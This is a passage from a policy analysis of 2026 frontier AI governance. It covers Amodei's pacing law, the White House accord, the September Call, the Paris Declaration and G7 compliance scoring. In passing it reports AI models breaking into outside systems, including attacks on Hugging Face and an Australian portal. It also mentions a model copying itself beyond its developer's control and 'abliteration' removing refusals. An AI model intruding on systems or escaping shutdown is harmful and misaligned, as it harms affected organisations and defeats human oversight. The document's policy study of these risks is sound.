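The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out in November and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI, and government powers over the pace of the frontier. The law would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

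The wait applies to a company's internal use of a model, so it addresses a danger that a review before release misses. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each much stronger model and immediately uses it to help build the next, completing about three a year. If all work stopped during a 90-day wait, each model would take 210 days, and the company would complete fewer than two a year. The real delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during the wait. Judging from these invented figures, the wait would slow development without coming close to stopping it.

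Much depends on the definition of "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by building a series of models, each too small an improvement on the last to trigger it. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait, not just with its immediate predecessor. The wait also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because a company has to test a model during those weeks.

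Amodei still opposes stopping development altogether. He thinks a pause is infeasible, would deprive people of AI's benefits and might let authoritarian states build the most powerful systems first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. The Chinese government may see little reason to accept a slowdown on those terms, since the controls are meant to keep China behind.

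*AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily started a 14-day version of the wait. That is less than a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require, but it is a real constraint if the company keeps to it when a competitor is ahead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the legislative plan had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic by 1 December.

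### The White House accord

Between the two essays, the Trump administration chose self-regulation. On 29 September six executives joined the president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies working on frontier models should have four layers of control:

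1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and stop it from getting into outside systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether anyone fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives everyone's reports

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no legal requirements, though it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. At the launch, Vice-President JD Vance likewise praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

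Amodei later described the accord as advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor can check a company's controls once a year without ever seeing how it trains a model the way an employee would. The final layer, a board committee, is also weak against the most important danger. It may catch managers who hide a problem from the directors, but it is less likely to object when the safe choice would cost the shareholders billions.

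The accord may still be useful. Companies that had no outside auditor now have to find one or explain why they haven't, and the public can ask whether they did. American consumer regulators can take action against a company that deceives customers about its practices, so breaking a public promise might eventually have legal consequences. But the accord itself contains no penalty, and a company that broke it would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's anger.

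The reactions Basu recorded show how differently people understood the text. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited the president's leadership.

### How industry influences AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Both conditions must hold, so a good rule that a company persuaded a government to adopt is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that officials came up with on their own.

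Wei and colleagues interviewed experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. There were 17 interviews, mostly with people from American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none with anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts named these channels of influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
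| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Managing what information policymakers receive | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to prestigious people | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured. They were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that keep out competitors. The sample is small. The interviewer also showed everyone a list of possible channels, so the counts reflect which ones the experts recognised rather than how well each works. The experts named 14 goals that regulation should serve, and people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about what counts as capture.

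Status and agenda-setting both help explain the outcome at Évian. Executives sat beside presidents as near equals and proposed an American-led solution before governments had settled on their own. This gave the companies' version of the problem a considerable early advantage, but it does not by itself amount to industry capture, particularly since the leaders adopted nothing binding.

The interviews took place before much of the companies' current political activity. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% from 2022 to 2023, and that industry employed 85% of them. OpenAI disclosed to Congress that it spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Political donations have grown too. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others backed a campaign group with more than $100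 million to support candidates who favour light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

These sums measure how hard companies tried to influence policy rather than whether they succeeded, and they show companies spending on conflicting aims. Meetings may matter more than spending but are harder to count. British ministers and European commissioners have to publish lists of their meetings with outside organisations, which anyone can check against the dates of a proposal. No law requires the White House to publish such lists.

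### Regulatory capture or limits on themselves

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had made the same charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that were hurting start-ups.

Rules on AI can favor large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion pays 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million pays half. Companies that helped write the tests will also find them easier to pass. A developer of open models may be unable to pass, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading the model.

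The reply to the accusation of regulatory capture is that the companies are asking for limits on themselves. Hassabis would exempt developers below the frontier from the tests, and a company able to train a frontier model already spends far more than the tests would cost. The wait would be hardest on the companies whose models improve fastest, including Anthropic. Outsiders with nothing to sell, including the state lawmakers, want many of the same things. Sacks isn't neutral either, since he made his career as a technology investor. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser's own interests.

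The charge is strongest against the parts of the proposals that call for tests that companies help to write, an antitrust exemption without clear boundaries, and a coalition that restricts foreign competitors' chips. It is weak against embedded evaluators and the wait, which bring an established company little except unwanted scrutiny and delay. One of the outcomes the experts feared was a government that leaves regulation to the industry. On that view, the accord that Sacks praised looks more like capture than the law he attacked does.

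### Four checks on a company's proposal

A leader's adviser can judge a company's proposal by asking who bears the cost, who writes the standard, who can enforce it, and whether the company already follows it without waiting for others. The adviser can't determine what an executive really wants, and doesn't need to know that to ask these questions.

| Proposal | Who bears the cost | Who writes the standard | Who can enforce it | Does the company act alone? |
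|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Frontier developers, including foreign and open-source ones | The body, at first with the companies | Nobody at first, later the US government | The proposal commits Google DeepMind to nothing |
| Employees' letter | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The signatories can't commit their employers |
| Pacing law | Frontier companies, including Anthropic | Congress, starting from one company's outline | The US government | Partly, with evaluators and a 14-day wait |
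| White House accord | The signatories, modestly | The companies, at regular meetings | Each company's own board | Yes, but nobody outside can compel it |

An estimate of a proposal's cost has to include what competitors would lose. A company may pay $50 million for testing and gain far more if the test keeps a rival out of the market, so an adviser should ask smaller and open-source developers what the proposal would cost them before accepting the main sponsor's estimate.

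Some company involvement is unavoidable, because the people who understand the newest models mostly work for the companies that build them. They can supply evidence and comment on drafts without voting on the pass mark. Enforcement needs a named agency that can enter a company's premises and delay a release. If leaders from several countries are to adopt the proposal, it also matters whether any government other than the American one has that power.

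The last check is the hardest to fake because acting alone costs money, but it has to allow for the problem of going first. Anthropic's wait of only 14 days is not a reason to dismiss Amodei's 60 to 90, since a longer wait might hand the lead to a less careful company. But if an executive proposes something that would cost little to do alone, such as reporting incidents within a day, and the company isn't doing it, the adviser has good reason to ask why before the leader takes up the rest of the plan.

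## A worked case: from the September Call to the Paris Declaration, 2026

The AI executives' warnings reached at least one prime minister. On 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre said that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced they were losing control of their products. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad and was ready to discuss AI at the UN General Assembly. Five days later, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the September Call. Seven weeks after that, a partly different group of leaders signed the Paris Declaration, this time together with AI companies. The two texts overlap enough for readers to trace each request from one to the other.

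### How Støre and Stubb found their signatories

Støre and Stubb needed little formal organization because an open appeal, unlike a summit statement, doesn't require consensus. Leaders who dislike it can decline to sign. Neither Norway nor Finland had a frontier AI company to protect. The drawback is that the governments whose agreement matters most can stay off the list without explaining why.

Leaders did much of the work through personal contact. Støre met Mark Carney in Ottawa on 20 September, the day before the launch. Their *Joint statement by Prime Minister Carney and Prime Minister of Norway* (reproduced in Elicksen, 2026) opens with defence, submarines and the Arctic, so AI was probably not the main reason for the visit. Even so, Carney's name was on the Call the next day. The date also helped, because leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week,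 which Støre said he would use to promote the initiative.

The two organisers described their aim a little differently. Støre said that the most advanced models had to develop at a pace that left people in control. Stubb said that people could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). In a Norwegian version of the same remark, the third option was to slow development down (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, 2026). If that version is accurate, Stubb was offering cooperation as an alternative to slowing down, while Støre came close to asking for a slowdown. The Call contains no request to slow down, so both men could sign it.

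### What the leaders asked for

The leaders addressed their three requests to different groups:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and to evaluations it can trust.
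3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

In the first request, leaders asked companies to accept mandatory tests, but only a government can make tests mandatory, and the signatories didn't promise to pass laws requiring them. The third request was cautious, since governments can explore an institution for years without creating one.

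The proposal was also easy to misread. In the English text, AI's capabilities trigger a meeting where states discuss them. The summary that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen took from the news agency NTB had the institution summoning states that cross the limits, which would make it a body for disciplining governments. The difference matters to anyone trying to recruit more leaders, who are more likely to accept a body that convenes them than one that disciplines them.

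Twenty-two people from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed at launch, according to the list published by the President of Finland. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. Foreign ministers carry less authority than leaders, although the Emirati minister is also deputy prime minister. Eleven of the countries are in Europe, and none are in Latin America or South Asia.

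The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), though other leaders could still join. Stanciuc counted 21 countries that day, which may reflect a late addition or a mistake. The Future of Life Institute gave a figure of 22 countries, apparently confusing countries with people.

On the day of the launch, an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what difference the Call would make. He conceded that the question was fair, but said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries control the most advanced research. A week later Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, reported that experts considered the Call toothless, and quoted Professor Morten Goodwin as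 saying that it had no real power.

Goodwin's description is accurate, but a statement written in days by governments of countries without frontier AI companies could hardly have had any power. It could present three requests to the governments and companies that do have power, with enough names attached to make the requests hard to ignore. Micaelsen's answer amounts to much the same claim.

### The Security Council on 23 September

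France had not signed the Call, but two days after its launch France convened the UN Security Council to discuss AI. The Council had first met on the subject in July 2023, when a co-founder of Anthropic spoke. This time chief executives took part. Amodei and Altman addressed the Council, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had attacked, joined by video.

Amodei and Altman both said that countries had to set safeguards before the technology became too powerful to control, and that no single company or country should hold all of its power. According to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Amodei also asked leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. The first request is a red line, and the others come close to what Støre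 and Stubb had asked for.

Yoshua Bengio also spoke to the Council, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the UN scientific panel he co-chairs had warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". The Council therefore heard from a scientist with an official UN role as well as from companies with a commercial interest.

The permanent members gave very different replies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the executives that governments could not leave the problem to them. He said Britain would make control of AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to new global governance. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology, warned against technological cliques and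 promoted open-source models. He was criticizing American dominance, but the kind of alliance Amodei had proposed at Évian would also fit his description of a clique.

Unlike the Call, a Security Council resolution can bind every UN member, but after Kratsios's speech the United States looked very likely to veto any resolution on oversight.

The first important text after the meeting was the White House accord, which Amodei and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed with four other executives on 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objected that no public authority would receive reports under the accord or be able to impose sanctions. So within a week two companies had asked governments for safeguards in New York and agreed in Washington to apply safeguards themselves. The speeches in New York are therefore a poor guide to what the same companies will be held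 to at home, though the difference isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a company can't force its own government to legislate and may take whatever it can get.

France kept the subject under discussion in Europe. At the end of October, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presented the French foreign minister's retrospective on the Council meeting. Less than two weeks later, Macron held his own meeting.

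### The Future of Life Institute's demands

The day after the Council met, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded to the week's speeches and to the Call. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the leaders' interest in pacing and coordination but wanted every country to enforce four measures immediately:

- licences that companies must obtain before developing a system and again before releasing it
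- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm
- a halt to developing the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement
- exclusion from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

The main difference between the Call and Aguirre's list is that the leaders' third request needs many UN members to agree, whereas a parliament can enact each of Aguirre's measures alone. That avoids the American veto. But licences for development and a halt to dangerous research work only where companies do the research, and they do hardly any of it in the 20 countries that signed. For Norway or Kenya, the useful measure is the power to exclude a product from the market, which would make the mandatory tests requested in the Call a condition of sale.

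Criminal liability could work against the leaders' second request, because an executive who might go to prison over an incident has a strong reason to hide it unless concealment carries a heavier penalty.

The institute responded again on 28 September, this time addressing the Call directly. Mark Brakel, its director of policy, urged pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement at once. The Call does not mention self-improvement or any other capability that companies should stop pursuing.

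### The meeting in Paris

Macron hosted the next round at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The participants included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary.

The resulting text is a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and a "declaration" in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

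The declaration's list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four research or campaign groups, with the statement still open to new endorsements. By the next morning, the Dutch government's copy listed nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, while the Japanese company Sakana AI and the four groups were no longer listed. Neither copy gives a reason.

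| | September Call, at launch | Paris Declaration, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Countries in both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | The same five |
| Countries in one only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone |
| G7 countries | Canada, Germany | Britain, Canada, France, Japan |
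| Other public bodies | European Commission | None |
| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The United States and China signed neither text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that Google and Meta did not sign the Paris one. Of the four AI developers whose models had broken into outside systems, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Macron nevertheless announced that he had obtained commitments from everyone. Everyone at the meeting may have promised something, but the American government did not put any promise in writing.

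### The three Paris commitments

The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The signatories want it to cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape control. They would use the existing network of national AI institutes to make test results easier to compare. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that might hold test methods and results.

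The second concerns responsibility. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, known risks and limitations, and to install ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

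This part of the text also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They do not promise to prevent it, and it is hard to see how they could once the weights are public.

The third commitment is to information sharing, reporting and early warning. Governments promise confidential channels through which AI employees and others can report serious risks without fear of dismissal or legal action. This is one of the firmest promises in the text, and it has no equivalent in the Call.

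Nothing in the Declaration is legally binding, but its verbs still matter. Critics can accuse a signatory of breaking a promise if it "commits" to something and doesn't do it, but not if it only "recognises the value" of doing it, because that expresses an opinion.

### Request by request

| What leaders asked for in September | What the signatories accepted in Paris | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Compliance with national standards throughout a model's life | Broader in time, but no longer mandatory everywhere |
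| Independent evaluators with sufficient access | Developers' support for evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Weaker |
| Common standards | A common framework, with published results in one format | More detailed |
| Shared reports of serious incidents | The value of sharing timely reports, including early warning signs | More detailed, but weaker |
| Expertise and trusted evaluation for every region | A public repository and more accessible test methods | Partly kept |
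| Exploring an international institution | Exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Much weaker |
| A meeting of states when AI crosses a threshold | Nothing | Dropped |

#### Testing

The testing request no longer includes the word "mandatory". Instead, the signatories promise to follow the standards of "competent national authorities", so the strength of the promise depends on where a company operates. In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a legal duty to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In the United States, federal testing is still voluntary, so an American company could keep the promise and face few tests at home.

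The promise on outside evaluators has several loopholes, because developers will support evaluation only where appropriate, in proportion to the risk, and in line with existing practices. A company that has never given an outside evaluator access could argue that its existing practice is to refuse. That argument would have been much harder to make under the September wording, which required enough access to assess the risks.

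The Paris text is better in one respect, because it covers a model's whole life cycle, including accidents during internal tests such as the attack on Hugging Face. Its promise of a shutdown mechanism explicitly extends to training and internal use.

That promise covers only operations within the developer's control, which leaves out a model that has copied itself to someone else's computers, arguably the case where people would most want to stop it. A shutdown mechanism also helps only if somebody notices that it is needed, and the signatories say only that developers recognise the importance of real-time monitoring.

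#### Incident reports

The Paris Declaration describes the task of incident reporting far better than the Call did. The signatories want a common way to classify incidents, including warning signs that come before serious harm. They also name the routes a report might take, from companies to governments, between governments, and between companies. An official setting up a reporting system could start from this description.

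But the signatories only recognise the value of doing these things, and they set no deadline. If the Declaration had been in force in June, OpenAI could have reported its intrusion into the Australian health-statistics portal only to the American government, or to nobody until its own review was finished, and still claimed that its information was "timely". The text doesn't clearly entitle the affected country to be told. Australia signed the Call, in which leaders asked for shared reports, but not the Declaration, which describes how sharing might work.

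#### The institution

The declaration cut the leaders' third request the most. In September they had named three functions for a possible institution: standards, meetings triggered by a capability threshold, and verification. The declaration leaves standards to national authorities and technical cooperation between them, and it mentions neither the meetings nor thresholds. Verification appears only as one word in a list of priorities, with no explanation of who would verify what. The word is missing from the Canadian copy of 9 November but is in the Dutch copy of 10 November, so someone evidently wanted it added.

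The Declaration reduces the idea of an institution to a clause in its section on incidents, where the signatories see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what its scope could be. In September leaders had at least assumed that an institution was worth exploring, whereas the Declaration leaves even its usefulness open. The Declaration also drops the UN's role, mentioning the UN only when it lists the Security Council meeting among earlier efforts.

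The Declaration also drops two general principles from the Call: that AI must remain under human direction and control, and that countries must develop and use it in line with international law. Keeping them would have required little of the signatories. The drafters may have left them out only because they wanted a more technical document.

### Wider agreement or a weaker one

The French presidency preferred the first reading. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presented the outcome as states, developers and researchers committing themselves to concrete action. Events partly supported this view. Three of the six large powers missing from the Call in September had signed the Paris text by 10 November. More importantly, no companies had backed the September request to companies, but the developers of several leading models had now signed promises about shutdown, disclosure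 and evaluation.

Campaigners with nearly the same goal disagreed about whether to endorse the text. In late September CeSIA, which co-manages the campaign for red lines, and AI Safety Connect had jointly asked for an authority with power to enforce rules. CeSIA said that the text lacked teeth. AI Safety Connect evidently thought it worth supporting, since in November it was among the four groups on the Canadian list, beside Bengio's research organisation, LawZero.

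The fall from 20 countries to nine is weaker evidence that agreement shrank than it seems. France wrote and hosted the Paris Declaration but had not signed the September Call. The Paris list was also only a day old, and a government missing from it may have refused, been slow to reply or never been invited.

Macron's earlier appeal on cybersecurity, the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, shows how such a list can grow. More than 50 states backed it at its launch in November 2018, but the United States joined only three years later, under a different president. The newer text had far fewer governments behind it at the start. Google and Facebook (now Meta) also signed the 2018 appeal.

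The evidence for softening is better because it comes from the wording and doesn't depend on who was invited. For the most part, the Paris text is more precise than the Call about work that companies or technical institutes can do themselves, but it is vaguer about, or omits, work that requires a government to compel a company or an international body to check on a government.

The text softened when the companies joined, but their influence does not fully explain the change. Amodei had called for mandatory tests in June and asked the Security Council for verification and common standards in September, so at least one company that signed had publicly supported more than the text contains. Nine governments and nine companies signed the same text, and the least willing of them probably limited how strong it could be. The drafters may also have hoped that mild wording would bring in the United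 States. If so, they gave up the institution and the thresholds, and the United States still did not sign.

On balance, the Declaration is a better starting point than the Call for technical cooperation, but a worse one for oversight. A campaign that wants comparable tests and earlier warnings should probably build on the Paris text, while one that wants an institution should go back to the September wording, which 20 governments had already accepted, and ask the 15 missing from Paris to endorse it again. Of those 15, Germany and the European Commission matter most because they represent a market that companies can't easily abandon.

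Britain has the next chance to combine the two. It signed in Paris, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the G20 presidency. British sherpas could take the description of incidents almost unchanged from the Declaration. They would still have to persuade the other members to specify who receives the reports, how quickly, and what happens when a report is alarming.

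## Checking whether leaders' promises are kept

G20 leaders don't have to carry out what British sherpas persuade them to sign. Most of the texts on frontier AI that leaders and companies have signed are also voluntary, so their value depends on whether the signatories act on them and whether anyone notices if they don't.

### Telling a commitment from a sentiment

A useful promise names who will act, describes an action that outsiders can observe, and sets a deadline. It is stronger if it also provides money and requires someone to report back. A statement with none of these features can't be checked, even if it begins with "we will".

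Researchers who count summit promises use a looser definition. The *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), from the University of Toronto's Global Governance Program, requires a commitment to be discrete, precise, politically binding and about the future, and to bind the leaders themselves. Much depends on the verb. "Commit", "agree" and "pledge" count, while "welcome", "urge" and "recognize the importance" don't. Deadlines, money, named agents and promises to review progress are optional and are known as catalysts.

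Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, lists the AI commitments that G7 leaders have made. Three of them show how much such promises vary:

| | "delivering a workplan on AI and energy, before the end of this year" (2025) | "We will power AI now and into the future" (2025) | "deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI" (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | "Relevant Ministers" | "We" | The institutes, by implication |
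| Observable action | Publishing a plan | None | Hardly any |
| Deadline | End of 2025 | None | None |
| Money | None | None | None |
| Report back | None | None | None |

Energy and environment ministers adopted the work plan in Toronto at the end of October 2025, two months early. It contained 21 further commitments, so the leaders had mainly committed their ministers to making new commitments. Kirton's list counts the promise to power AI as a commitment, although nobody could ever show that leaders had broken it. The sentence on institutes is the closest to frontier AI safety, but a few extra phone calls would satisfy it.

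A commitment on frontier AI that passed the whole test might read: "By 1 June 2027 each member's AI institute will publish its results from a shared test of one frontier model. Members will provide £20 million for this work, and the OECD will tell leaders at their next summit which institutes published." The date and the sum are invented. Governments would probably resist the OECD reporting most, because it would produce a public list of those whose institutes had not published.

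### The G7's record since Charlevoix

Critics often accuse G7 and G20 members of failing to keep their commitments, as Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, acknowledge. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students that Kirton directs in Toronto, has tested the accusation every year since 1996. Its figures on AI are the longest record of what leaders have promised on the subject:

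| Summit | Commitments on AI | Score for those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 75% (one assessed) |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 100% (one assessed) |
| United States 2020 | 0 | |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 94% (one assessed) |
| Elmau 2022 | 0 | |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | 100% (one assessed) |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | None listed |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 48, plus 22 on quantum technology | 90% (three assessed) |
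| Évian 2026 | 0, apart from 10 on children's safety online | Too early |

The counts should be read with care. One Charlevoix sentence about involving women, underrepresented populations and marginalised people in AI counts as three commitments. Kirton classes 21 of the 24 commitments as dealing with risks, but his idea of risk is broad and seems to include privacy, stereotypes and retraining for workers. By 2025 leaders were much more interested in the rewards, and only eight of the 47 commitments in the Kananaskis statement on AI recognised any risk (17%, down from 88%).

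The zero for Évian is also debatable. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*, found no general AI commitments and no reaffirmation of the previous year's 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, points out that leaders agreed to share data and work on common standards for assessing AI models, and that they asked an existing group of cyber experts to exchange information about frontier models. The text Bitter quotes for these measures sets no deadlines.

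Kirton averaged the four scores up to 2023, got 92%, and concluded that governments do at home what G7 leaders promise together. He was writing for a lunch discussion that Amazon's cloud-computing business helped to organise. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Analysts had scored only four of the 32 AI commitments that leaders made from 2018 to 2023, and neither those four nor the three from 2025 required a government to make a frontier model safer. The first four concerned retraining workers, sharing research, rallying partners around an open and human-centred approach to AI, and telling ministers to start a discussion process. The later three concerned closing digital divides with developing countries, helping small businesses adopt AI, and using AI in energy systems.

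Scott, in the 2026 summit guide *G7 France*, reports average compliance of 74% with 22 commitments on all digital subjects, slightly below the G7's overall average of 78%. Britain leads with 90%, the United States has 76% and Italy has 51%. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) gives the same 74% as the score for AI and quantum technology. Anyone who cites a compliance rate for AI should therefore check which promises it covers.

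### How the scoring works

Analysts give each member +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for failure. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100.

Suppose five of nine members score +1, two score 0 and two score −1:

- Average: (5 + 0 − 2) ÷ 9 = 0.33
- Percentage: (0.33 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100 = 67%

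Only five of the nine members kept the promise, which is 56%, not the two-thirds that a score of 67% might suggest. The score would also be 67% if three members had complied fully and six partially, with none refusing. If all nine had started work and none had finished, it would be 50%.

For example, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scored the seven countries and the European Union on their 2025 promise to keep investing in AI programmes for small businesses. Japan and the United States got 0 and the other six got +1, for an average of 0.75, which converts to 88%.

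Across all subjects, the members scored 80% on the Kananaskis commitments, down from 92% for the previous summit. The 80% score covers only 20 of the 148 commitments. The lowest score among them was 31%, for developing a roadmap for trade in critical minerals.

### What seems to raise compliance

The researchers' advice is fairly consistent. *The G7's Response to AI Governance* (Rapson, 2024) recommends that leaders name the organisations that would carry out their AI promises and commit specific sums. Scott recommends more commitments on AI, stronger G7 institutions and meetings of the responsible ministers. The Évian leaders did little of this. They set precise deadlines in eight of their 172 commitments and promised to review progress on only one subject, cancer.

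Kirton also argues that leaders keep ambitious promises better than cautious ones. At the 1996 summit, compliance averaged 78% for ambitious promises and 60% for the others. For Kananaskis, halfway through the year, the Global Governance Program gives 78% and 35%, but its formula halves the score of every unambitious promise. Without the halving, the 35% would be about 70%, leaving a gap of about eight points, based on only 20 promises.

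The analysts also judge whether a promise is "ambitious" by its verb, so a promise to "promote" something counts as ambitious and a promise to "continue" it doesn't, however hard either would be. In development policy, Dobson found in *G7 France* that high compliance consistently came from cheap actions directly within leaders' control. This may explain part of the apparent benefit of deadlines, since leaders are more willing to set a date for work that officials have nearly finished.

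Naming who will act and by when is still worthwhile because it makes a broken promise much easier to prove, even if it doesn't make a government more likely to act.

### What a score leaves out

The scores don't measure whether an action reduced any risk, which is their largest omission. The Toronto analysts score what governments do and treat the results separately, as "third-order compliance". A government could earn +1 by paying for an AI testing programme that finds nothing. It could also earn +1 for something it was going to do anyway, because the analysts don't require proof that the summit caused the action. In some cases, a country that had already fulfilled a commitment before the summit gets full marks for not reversing what it did.

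Every member also counts equally, which is a particular problem for frontier AI. Suppose the G7 promised to require safety tests for frontier models, and every member did except the United States, which refused. Seven scores of +1 and one of −1 average 0.75, or 88%. That matches the real score for the small-business promise, but most frontier developers would face no new test at home. The handbook suggests weighting members' scores by the size of their economies, but for frontier AI it would be better to weight them by how many frontier developers they have.

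Analysts rely on public information and record a failure if they find no evidence either way. This rule is sensible for most subjects because it makes governments responsible for showing what they did. But it works badly for classified tests of a model's ability to attack networks, because a government might keep its promise and be unable to say so.

A campaign could track results more directly by recording what share of new frontier models an outside institute tested before release, or how many days passed before an affected government learned of an intrusion. For the June intrusion in Australia, the delay was 98 days. If delays got shorter over several years, that would be better evidence of progress than a high compliance score, although companies can also make the figure look better by not reporting incidents at all.

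### What companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are easier to check than most leaders' texts because they named the companies, specified an action that was easy to observe, and set a deadline. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what threshold a risk became intolerable. The threshold details were due before the summit in France in early 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

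Sixteen companies signed at first and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR also kept a public list of the policies each company had published, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list is undated but was probably current soon after the Paris summit, since it still shows the trial version of OpenAI's framework, which the company replaced in April 2025.

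| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
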